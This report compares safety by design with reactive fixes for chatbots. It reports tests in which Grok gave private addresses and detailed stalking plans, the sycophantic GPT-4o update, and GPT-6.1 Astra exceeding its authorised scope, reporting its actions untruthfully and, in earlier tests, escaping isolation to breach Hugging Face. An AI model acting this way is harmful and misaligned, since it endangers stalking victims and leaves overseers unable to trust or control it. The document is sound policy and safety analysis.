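# Safety by design and reactive fixes: what regulators ask of AI developers before a chatbot is released

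## Preventing a harm before release and correcting it afterwards

Safety by design means finding a product's foreseeable harms before release and building the product to prevent them or make them less frequent. A reactive fix is a change a company makes to a released product after someone reports a harm. Engineers and privacy officials used versions of this distinction long before regulators applied it to chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok that answer requests written in ordinary language.

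Nobody can predict every request a chatbot will receive. Some people will ask for help with technology-facilitated abuse, which means stalking, harassing or controlling someone through devices, accounts or online services. The victim is usually not the person using the chatbot and may never learn that it was involved, so a company that relies on victims' reports may wait a long time to receive one.

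### How developers build a chatbot, and where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful output. A chatbot can have safeguards in several places, and their location affects how easily a developer can change them later. A developer can change some in an evening but must retrain the model to change others.

Developers first collect an immense number of text documents, largely from the internet, and clean them. They then use the documents to train a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In this stage, called pre-training, the model processes the documents while the training procedure adjusts the weights to capture patterns in the text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided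 by more than 100 experts.

A developer can already filter out harmful material at this point. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, which is discouraging for preventing stalking. A developer could leave out all virology papers, but a stalker mostly needs everyday knowledge about phones, accounts and maps, and a chatbot without that knowledge would be of little use to anyone.

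In post-training, developers refine the model with examples of good answers and ratings of its own attempts. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. Refusal training lags behind new attacks because developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, and people keep finding new ways to disguise requests. Bengio and colleagues describe a project in which the public contributed over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

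To turn a trained model into a product, the developer adds standing instructions (also known as a system prompt), which the model receives before every conversation. Filters check both the user's request and the model's answer. They are often small models themselves, and Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Many chatbots can also search the web or use other tools. This widens the problem, because a chatbot with live search can look up a private person who doesn't appear in its training data.

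Account monitoring comes last and tracks the user's conduct over time. *Building safeguards for Claude*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, lists it with usage policy, model training and testing as parts of one system. Enforcement can mean a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals against bans and reversed about 1,700 bans, equal to about 3 per cent of the number of appeals. These figures relate to wrongful bans, not to how many abusers the monitoring missed. A ban also usually comes after the user has received some answers.

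OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusually exact timings for how quickly the company acted on reports of a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a ChatGPT update on a Friday, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their worst impulses. OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Producing a better version took longer because every update needs new post-training, and OpenAI had released only five major updates in about a year. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI therefore promised to change its training methods as well as its standing instructions.

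Going back to an earlier version helps only if the new version introduced the fault. If every version gives the harmful answer, the developer has to work around the fault with instructions and filters while it trains another model.

| Safeguard | What a developer can change within hours | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing in the released model | Pre-training again (weeks or months), or further training to suppress what the model learned |
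| Refusal training | Nothing, except by restoring an earlier version | A new round of post-training and tests |
| Standing instructions | The wording, for all users at once | Checking that the new wording does not spoil other answers |
| Input and output filters | Blocked terms and the filter's strictness | Retraining the filter to recognise a new kind of request |
| Search and other tools | Switching a tool off or narrowing what it can fetch | Training the model to judge when a search is harmful |
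| Account monitoring | Suspending a reported account | Building a detector for a pattern of abuse nobody had looked for |

Quick fixes such as filters do not change the model's abilities, so the harmful answer can return when a user rewords the request or a developer builds another product on the same model without the filter.

### Why a developer cannot recall published weights

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from these open-weight models, which they can study and adapt for far less money than building their own.

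The developer, however, loses most of the layers in the table. It has no accounts to monitor and no filter between the user and the model, and the user writes the standing instructions. The released weights keep their refusal training, but a user with some skill can undo it by training the model a little further on harmful examples. If someone reports a harm, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it. Hosting sites can take the old files down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

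A reactive fix for an open-weight model protects only the people who choose to install it, and a stalker won't install it, so developers have to rely on work done before publication. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can protect against later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. A developer can also release the model in stages, first to a small group and then to larger ones, and stop if testers find a problem.

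### Where safety by design comes from

The idea that some protections are better than others comes from machinery. ISO (2003), the international standards organisation, called inherently safe design "the first and most important step" in reducing a machine's risks, followed by guards and then information for the user. Protection built into the machine tends to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. For example, the designer of a press should first reduce its force, if possible, until it cannot crush a hand, then add a cage, and then print a warning. ISO (2010) kept a ranking of measures and combined it with a procedure for identifying each hazard, estimating its risk and judging whether the risk is acceptable.

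The ranking also applies to chatbots, though imperfectly. Removing the hazard would mean withholding an ability, for example by giving a chatbot no means of searching for private individuals. Filters are guards. Refusal training is also more like a guard than inherent design, even though it changes the model's weights, because the model keeps the ability and a clever request can still reach it. Warnings and terms of use again come last, and they do almost nothing to prevent stalking, because the person who reads the warning is the one who intends the harm.

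*Platform Design and the Risk of Online Violence Against Women and Girls*, a study commissioned in 2022 by the UK's technology department (DSIT), found that many safety features on social media left users to protect themselves. The researchers interviewed 32 platform staff, campaigners and experts, and also found that companies which spoke of safety by design applied it inconsistently.

The other source of safety by design is privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, developed in the 1990s. Her first principle is that designers should prevent intrusions on privacy rather than offer remedies for them. The European Union later wrote the idea into its General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has required organisations to build data protection into a system both when they plan it and while they run it, and to set the defaults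 so that the system uses no more personal data than it needs. This tradition suits chatbots better than the machinery rules do in two respects, because it deals with harm done through information and protects people whether or not they are customers.

### A difference of degree

In practice the two approaches overlap. Before the flattery episode, OpenAI's release checks for new ChatGPT models did not include a test for flattery. Afterwards OpenAI began adding such tests, which was a reactive fix for the April version and safety by design for every later one. A filter that a developer adds after a news report can also serve both purposes if someone saves the offending requests and runs them against each later model. Otherwise the fault may return in the next model.

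Safety by design also continues after release. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, describes it as including constant monitoring for unexpected harms after deployment.

An assessment before release can also be worth very little. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) warn that without outside oversight companies may "go through the motions" and produce the required plans in the most formulaic way. Their warning carries some weight because the two, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, otherwise favour rules built on planning. One way to tell whether an assessment is more than a formality is to check whether a bad result can stop a release. At the time of the April update, OpenAI's tests for misuse by malicious users could block a launch, but the company used its tests for deception mostly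 to track progress.

The remaining difference between preventing a harm and correcting it afterwards is who finds the fault. Before release, a tester finds it and the harmful answer goes no further, but after release the person who finds it may be someone already harmed, such as a person who was followed home.

### Process, outcome and proof

A law or regulator can require a developer to carry out a risk assessment, a written account of how the product could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm is, and what the developer is doing about it. Coglianese and Crum call requiring a process like this management-based regulation. They recommend it for AI because a general chatbot has too many uses, and they change too fast, for a regulator to write detailed rules in advance. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If a law forbids developers to use data on race, a model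 may still pick up race from postal codes and discriminate as before.

They point to other fields where planning rules worked. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and food-borne illness fell after similar rules for food producers. Officials in those fields can check whether the plans helped by measuring pollutants and counting cases of illness. This is harder to do for online abuse of women, which weakens the parallel. DSIT notes that such abuse is chronically underreported, and a chatbot's part in it is even harder to see.

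An outcome rule instead forbids a product from doing a certain thing, whatever the developer did to prevent it. Car brakes, for example, have to pass a standard performance test. Coglianese and Crum accept that a few such rules could suit chatbots, and suggest one that would require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Under an outcome rule, a victim can use the chatbot's answer to show the breach without seeing the company's files. However, the rule needs a clear line between allowed and forbidden answers, which is often hard to draw for stalking. Many questions, such as how phones can be tracked, are dual-use requests that both an abuser and a victim might make. An outcome rule also tends to be enforced only after the forbidden answer has appeared. Until then, it relies on the developer's fear of a penalty, and the developer decides how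 much testing to do in response.

Alternatively, the rule can require the developer to show pre-deployment evidence, meaning test results and documents that exist before release and bear on how the product will behave. The fullest form is a safety case, which engineers define as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Coglianese and Crum regard audits and disclosure as the means of ensuring that a process is followed honestly, and leave open whether test results should go only to the regulator or to everyone. Unless the rule also sets a pass mark, a developer can publish a poor result and release the product anyway. A good result is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because models can often distinguish a test from real use.

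For chatbots, the evidence usually comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Testers often summarise the results as a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the chatbot declines. Even when this rate is high, a user who keeps trying may get a harmful answer. If a chatbot declined 95 of 100 such requests, and each attempt were independent with the same odds, a person who tried ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal, so the true chance could be well above or below that.

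A chatbot can also easily reach a high refusal rate through over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. A chatbot that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, but it would turn away a woman who wants to know whether her former husband can see where her phone is. Testers measure over-refusal with a separate set of harmless requests, and a developer that reports only its refusal rate leaves out this half of the result.

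## Grok's instructions for stalking

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. People can use it on its own website and app, or tag it in a conversation on the social network X, where it replies publicly. In late November 2025, the media personality Dave Portnoy posted a photograph on X of the lawn at his Florida home. Another user asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied with what appeared to be the full address. The reply was still online, and X had counted more than 1.3 million views, when Wilkins reported it in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* for the technology news site Futurism.

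Mint's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* describes an earlier warning sign, in which Grok used 30 days of a man's posts on X to estimate when he would be asleep, while other users were asking it about assaulting him. After the Portnoy reply, Futurism's reporters tested how Grok would treat people who weren't famous. They published two tests within about a week, the first on home addresses and the second on stalking.

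### The home-address test

The reporters gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 private individuals, usually with little more than a request for an address. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them. For seven it gave an address where the person used to live, and for four a workplace. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often a list of people with similar names. It flatly declined once. (These figures add up to 34, so the dozen is presumably approximate.)

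Grok linked 21 of the 33 people to a place where they live, work or used to live. Wrong answers are also dangerous, because they can send a stalker to a stranger's home. Grok often added details nobody had asked for, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives.

Twice, Grok showed the user two answers and asked them to pick one. Developers commonly use such choices to train later versions of their models. Both answers were lists of names and addresses, so a user who thought Grok should have refused could not choose a refusal.

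The sample is small, and Harrison Dupré doesn't explain how the reporters chose the names. Some people are much easier to find than others, so the test doesn't measure how often Grok would find a typical person. But Grok rarely refused. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined comparable requests and cited privacy, so a developer could build a general chatbot that refuses such requests.

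### The stalking test

In the second test, the reporters asked for help approaching or following particular kinds of people, Harrison Dupré writes in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*.

The first question was a hypothetical about an ex-partner and used the word "stalker". Grok answered with a phased plan that started just after a break-up. The plan covered secret tracking, surveillance of the person's devices and blackmail with intimate images, recommended specific products, and ended with how the stalker might become violent. Harrison Dupré considers the possibility that someone who fears an ex-partner might also want to know what stalkers do, but points out that plenty of published material already serves that purpose and that the answer's detail was more useful to a stalker than to a victim.

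The next target was an invented classmate whom the user wanted to "surprise". This time the reporters did not mention stalking, though Grok called its suggestions "non-stalker ways" of running into her. Grok suggested learning her timetable and offered to help plan the timing of an encounter. When the reporters named a university and said she played a sport there, Grok searched match schedules and social media profiles and made the plan more specific.

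The reporters also told Grok that a world-famous pop star was the user's girlfriend and had been ignoring the user. Grok accepted this and reassured the user that she would soon be in touch. When they asked how to surprise her in person, it gave map links to hotels where it claimed she was staying, suggested a time of day to wait outside, and advised the user to approach with "zero creep factor". A deluded fan could have followed this plan to her hotel.

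When the reporters asked how to meet a professional athlete at home, Grok said it couldn't help, but then described the house and suggested other places where the user might run into him. A tester who read only the first sentence would count this as a refusal.

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the ex-partner questions, and some of them suggested mental health care. Harrison Dupré reports that the leading chatbots also resisted the other requests. Futurism did not publish the number of requests or how often it repeated each one, so its test gives no refusal rate for stalking. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on another day. Even so, a few examples are enough to show that Grok could produce such plans for an ordinary user who had not tried to disguise the request.

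### Why the safeguards let the requests through

xAI hasn't published an explanation. The fullest outside analysis is by McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls from Durham and Swansea universities. They took their examples of Grok's stalking advice from Futurism, so their study does not confirm the tests independently. What they add is a close reading of xAI's policies and published instructions.

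xAI's acceptable use policy forbids stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and violations of privacy. The company had therefore foreseen the harm. But the policy is addressed to users, and McGlynn and colleagues found no public description of how Grok itself should recognise and refuse such requests. The terms of service also make users responsible for Grok's answers and require them to cover xAI's losses, which does little for the person being followed. X has stricter rules on abuse and personal information, but they apply only when people use Grok through X, and the reporters tested addresses on Grok's website.

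xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions, and McGlynn and colleagues quote a section that takes priority over all the others. It tells Grok to refuse when a user shows "clear intent" to engage in certain prohibited activities, but otherwise to "assume good intent" and not to lecture people who ask something edgy. xAI gave a sensible reason for this in its system card, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025): a model has little context and often cannot tell malicious intent from curiosity. A chatbot that always assumed the worst would constantly refuse harmless requests.

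A request for an address, however, usually reveals no intent. An old friend and a violent former husband would type the same words, and xAI's rule gives Grok no reason to refuse either. The chatbots that declined cited privacy, which suggests that they withhold a private person's address no matter who asks. Such a rule will frustrate some old friends, but it doesn't require the model to guess what the user wants.

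The instructions probably failed on the ex-partner question for a different reason. The user mentioned stalking but asked hypothetically, so Grok could treat the question as curiosity. The policy in the Grok 4 Fast card also refers to "severe, imminent harm", which describes a bomb threat better than stalking. Stalking often consists of acts that look minor individually, such as finding out when a class ends, and McGlynn and colleagues note that such abuse tends to escalate gradually.

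The input filters that xAI describes cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, so they would not stop a request for a stranger's address.

Live search made the consequences worse. xAI says it tries to minimise personal information in its training data, but Grok can search the web and public posts on X while it answers. McGlynn and colleagues warn that a stalker can use this to get up-to-date advice that combines a target's posts, locations and other personal details.

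Tests before release might have caught all this, but xAI's published tests did not cover it. The company released an earlier model, Grok 4, in July 2025 without a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). McGlynn and colleagues could not tell from the card xAI later published exactly which crimes the company had tested. The Grok 4 Fast card, which reuses the same test, lists all twelve, including child sexual exploitation, terrorism, weapons, drugs, hacking and attacks on infrastructure, but not stalking, harassment or invasion of privacy. The hacking category might cover a request to break into an ex-partner's phone, but not a request for a home address or a classmate's timetable.

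Futurism did not name the version it tested, but it was probably Grok 4.1, which had been in xAI's web and mobile apps since 17 November. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refuses "almost all harmful requests" in chat. It answered 5 to 7 per cent of several thousand test requests, depending on whether it reasoned before replying. Each request was a single message, whereas Grok developed the plan for the classmate over several messages. The model card covers harassment only in a separate benchmark for models that carry out tasks, and gives one combined result for harassment, fraud, cybercrime and other misuse.

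The 5 to 7 per cent figure may be accurate, but it is almost no help in judging whether Grok would give instructions for stalking. A reader of the card in November 2025 could not have predicted what Futurism's reporters would find a few weeks later.

A technology worker interviewed by McGlynn and colleagues gives a possible reason for this kind of gap. Violence against women involves subjects that companies assign to separate teams, such as child safety, harassment and adult content. Someone responsible for the whole problem has to argue with several specialists, each committed to their own subject. The interviewee is not linked to a named company, so this may not be what happened at xAI.

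Another interviewee argued that gender-based violence can take such varied forms that tests before release can catch only some of them, and that companies need strong monitoring afterwards. That is surely right about unusual schemes, but a rejected ex-partner who wants to follow someone is one of the most familiar kinds of stalker, and a tester could have written the ex-partner question at the very start of testing. Harrison Dupré cites an estimate by an American stalking prevention centre that about one in three women and one in six men experience stalking in their lifetime.

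### What xAI said and changed

Futurism asked xAI for comment on both tests and reported no reply. The security writer Cluley (2025) summarised the tests on 8 December in *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best* and also reported no response.

At the end of that month, xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a general statement of how it manages risk. The framework gives Grok's availability to the public as an example of evaluating a model in real-world use and "mitigating risks in real-time", which amounts to relying partly on reactive fixes. In the case of the stalking instructions, reporters had noticed the harm and told xAI.

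xAI's later system cards show some general improvement. The company reran its old refusal test for the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and changed the test for the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Date of card | Harmful chat requests answered | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 0% | Twelve kinds of serious crime; by mistake, xAI ran only the English requests |
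| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 5–7% | The same test in six languages |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 0% | The same test |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.9% | The major categories in xAI's policy, with intent ranging from overt to well hidden |

The change for Grok 4.6 is promising, since a stalker is likely to hide the purpose of a request. But xAI reports only one figure for all the categories combined, with no separate result for stalking or privacy. Grok 4.6's safety training still teaches it to refuse requests that show clear intent. xAI had not yet put the model in the consumer apps when it published the card.

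The Grok 4.20 card also reports how Grok 4.1 did in an automated audit that xAI had begun to use, in which a program builds detailed scenarios that press a model to misbehave. In the chat scenarios about misuse, Grok 4.1 cooperated 33 per cent of the time and Grok 4.20 cooperated 14 per cent of the time. The figure for Grok 4.1 is about five times the share of harmful requests it had answered in the test before its release. The two tests measure different things, so both results could be correct, but Grok 4.1 looked much less safe in the audit. xAI does not say whether any scenario involved stalking.

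On its catalogue page *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, Microsoft rated that model, a close relative of Grok 4.1, less safe than others it had evaluated and offered through the same service.

There is no public record that xAI fixed the answers Futurism reported, and no published retest of Grok with the same or similar requests. xAI may have made a change without announcing it. But when McGlynn and colleagues published their analysis in March 2026, three months after the tests, they still described the instruction to assume good intent as part of Grok's published prompts.

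### Refuge's tests

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity with a specialist technology team, has also tested chatbots. Emma Pickering, who leads the team, described the results to McGlynn and colleagues in January 2026. When Refuge's staff asked how to stalk someone without the person knowing and how to post harmful messages anonymously, chatbots gave advice on both. Some offered further ways to avoid being identified without being asked, and one suggested a forum where the user could find like-minded people.

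Pickering also said that some chatbots have better safeguards than others, but that advice meant for a victim can still contain information that a chatbot would refuse to give an apparent abuser. Dual-use requests like these are difficult because a safety plan has to explain what a stalker might do, or the victim cannot prepare for it. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that chatbots could direct victims to specialist services instead. But chatbots have started to send Refuge many people whom other organisations should be helping, and its staff have to sort through the additional calls.

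*AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge*, by the Christian charity CARE, quotes Pickering's further concern that an abuser can use a chatbot to produce menacing messages around the clock. She said many survivors find such abuse relentless.

Refuge's staff know how abusers behave, so their questions are probably more realistic than most. However, the published accounts omit the chatbots' names, the number of requests the staff made and how often the chatbots refused. Refuge withheld the names for legal reasons, according to *Chatbots are being used to facilitate violence against women* (Imnobody4, 2026), a post on the parenting forum Mumsnet that quotes The Times. The tests are good evidence that the problem is wider than one bad answer from one product. But they cannot show which developer should fix what, and nobody can repeat them to check whether a later version does better.

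### Cases in which stalkers used chatbots

Futurism's reporters and Refuge's staff tested chatbots by posing as stalkers. Real stalkers have also used chatbots, though the cases McGlynn and colleagues collected look rather different from these tests.

In one American case, a court convicted a man of stalking and harassment after he built chatbots that impersonated a former friend. He gave one of them personal details about her, including her work history and her husband's name. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and invited them to her home, and some came. He built the chatbots on services that let people design their own characters, so he could use them to carry out the abuse and not just to get advice.

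Another man, who was convicted of stalking many women, used ChatGPT obsessively. Screenshots obtained by Rolling Stone show the chatbot affirming his delusions about the victims while he threatened them and published their private details. He is probably the man in a case Harrison Dupré mentions, in which the US Department of Justice alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a violent stalker.

In February 2026 Futurism reported at least ten cases in which a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, had reinforced a user's fixation on another person. Some users came to believe they had a special or divine bond with the person, and others believed the person had seriously wronged them. Several went on to commit harassment, stalking or domestic abuse.

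In these later cases, the chatbots mainly gave encouragement, and no published account identifies a stalker who followed a plan from Grok. This may only reflect how cases come to light, since victims rarely see the stalker's conversations. It is also hard to know what the stalkers would have done without a chatbot, because some were already obsessed or deluded. Still, the cases suggest that a test limited to requests for instructions would miss much of the harm, because a chatbot that refused every such request could still tell a user that a frightened woman secretly loved him.

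### Could a stalker use a search engine instead?

One defence of Grok is that the home addresses it revealed were already on the web, often on the sites of data brokers, companies that collect personal records, link them to a name and sell them. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the American privacy organisation EPIC, points out that Futurism's own screenshots show a data broker credited for some of the addresses. Abusers have used data brokers for decades and can find them with a search engine. Harrison Dupré accepts that the brokers generally do not break federal privacy law.

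Sherman's own brief experiment strengthens this defence, because it shows that even a chatbot that refuses may delay a determined stalker by only a question or two. Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for someone's home address, without naming anyone, and all four declined. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else one might find an address. Gemini named several data brokers. ChatGPT described the kinds of sources available and named brokers only when Sherman asked again.

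Harrison Dupré replies that brokers' sites are crowded and confusing, whereas Grok searched them quickly and checked the results against social media, workplace websites and school records. This is plausible, and less effort probably matters most for someone acting on impulse. But nobody has measured the difference. Futurism did not test how many addresses people with only a search engine could find for the same 33 names, or how long it would take them. Grok also returned the wrong person in about a dozen cases.

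The defence works less well in the classmate's case. A search engine could find the university's match schedule, but the user would have to think of looking for it, combine it with other sources and work out where to stand and when. Grok did that work and offered to do more. McGlynn and colleagues concede that ordinary search engines provide general information about abuse, but they worry more that a chatbot can fit its answer to one target and improve it with every follow-up question. They also note that in English criminal law, a person who helps with a crime cannot escape liability by showing that the criminal could have found help elsewhere, although a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the maker of a general chatbot intended to help.

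The comparison with a search engine is weakest where the chatbot encourages the user. Grok told its user to send a pop star one calm message and wait, because she "always comes back softer", and then helped plan a visit to her hotel. A search for her tour dates would return a list of pages, without confirming that she was the user's girlfriend.

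## Two OpenAI models: one withdrawn after release, one held back before it

When Grok reassured a user about his imaginary relationship with a pop star, it showed a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says this happens because models that pursue human approval learn to give answers people like instead of better ones.

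The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had this fault. In September 2026 the company shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release because of its own test results.

### Why flattery matters for abuse

The April update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model complimented users, but OpenAI admitted that it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Suppose a man tells such a chatbot that his former partner humiliated him and owes him an explanation. The chatbot agrees, and agrees again the next evening when he has thought of more grievances. After a week of this, with no chance for her to give her side, he may think it reasonable to wait outside her office.

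Chatbots have encouraged stalkers by affirming their fixations in the same way. State attorneys general in the US have since pressed AI companies about their chatbots' flattery of users.

In one example from April, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI's accounts do not connect the update with any stalking case, and most users had it for only a few days. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them.

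### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

In post-training, each of the model's answers receives a score, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In an example with invented numbers, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, so training favours honesty. Users, however, give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the developer adds the users' ratings at half weight, the honest answer totals 10 and the flattering one 10.5, so training now favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed.

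OpenAI believes that something like this happened, though it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, and the fault may have come from combining them. In its first account, OpenAI said more simply that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

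The ratings also come only from the user, which matters in cases of abuse. A man who likes being told that his former partner wronged him can rate the answer highly, but she has no way to mark it down.

### The checks before the April release

OpenAI described its release process in a second account, a few days after the first. The software developer Willison (2025) had found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

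Staff ran the new version through stored sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.

Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly reported, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

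The safety tests that could block a launch were poorly suited to finding the fault because they focused mostly on malicious users, and someone who wants sympathy for a grievance is not obviously malicious. OpenAI also tested answers on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. It had research projects on related problems, including users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet turned them into release tests. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had no test for whether a model followed that rule, just as xAI had none for its ban on stalking.

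Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Users of the new version seemed to like it. This was almost bound to happen because people enjoy flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and also measured approval in the test, so the test could easily reward the flattery that OpenAI needed to catch.

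The numbers were good, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

Besides adding tests for flattery, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block one.
- It would do so even on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, when the A/B tests looked good.
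- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In the first account, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities. That choice probably does little to prevent abuse, since someone with a grievance is unlikely to choose a chatbot that argues with them.

### What makes a test a release gate

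A test is a release gate if a bad result can stop the launch. To create one, a developer needs to set a threshold in advance, give someone the authority to stop the launch, and record the decision.

Without a threshold, people with a launch date to meet can decide that a poor result is good enough. For flattery, a team could write down before testing that the new version must not endorse a user's harmful belief in more than, say, 2 per cent of test conversations, or more often than the current version does. OpenAI had no such measure in April 2025, so it had to weigh the experts' unease against favourable ratings.

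Ideally, the authority to stop a launch should belong to someone who doesn't gain from the launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) divides this authority for the most severe risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

A record of a release decision should give the threshold, the result, who decided and why, so that a regulator or a new employee can see whether someone relaxed the threshold after a model failed. OpenAI's account of the April decision is unusually frank, but the company wrote it after users had complained.

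OpenAI's promise to block launches on testers' judgement fits this scheme awkwardly, because nobody can set a threshold for "slightly off". The promise is still sensible, since the testers were the only people in the process who noticed anything wrong. A company could decide beforehand who must answer a tester's objection, and keep the answer on file.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model carries out without human help. Such a model can operate other software on the user's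 behalf, so testers have to check what it does as well as what it writes.

Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. Ray adds that the model went beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for directions, and that OpenAI considered its level of deception high.

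In these cases, the model failed the person giving it instructions. A model that passed both tests perfectly would do exactly what its user authorised and report it honestly, even if the user were a stalker. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence of OpenAI's willingness to stop a launch, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded to a request to follow someone.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own. Jain explained it publicly but did not necessarily make it. The procedure in the Preparedness Framework may not have applied, because the framework centres on dangerous abilities and the reported faults concerned conduct. OpenAI was also already rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging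 Face breach*.

That breach happened during internal cybersecurity tests, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. (Alignment here means that a model does what its developer and users intend.) OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another case, in which staff using a long-running model saw failures that its release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access and built new tests from those failures.

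So the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may have come partly from earlier reactive fixes. Learning from an incident in this way would be to OpenAI's credit, but it also suggests that a test that blocks release over stalking might come about the same way, after an incident that harms a person rather than Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI publishes a great deal about the models it releases. The contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor, list tests for obeying restrictions and for deceiving users, as well as outside alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

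The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, seems to have no comparable document. The recent entries in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's public collection of system cards, include a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but not Astra. This is not surprising, since system cards usually accompany releases. But the public learned only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", not what OpenAI's standard was or how far short the model fell.

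### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The public evidence reveals more about changes to the tests than about changes to the model.

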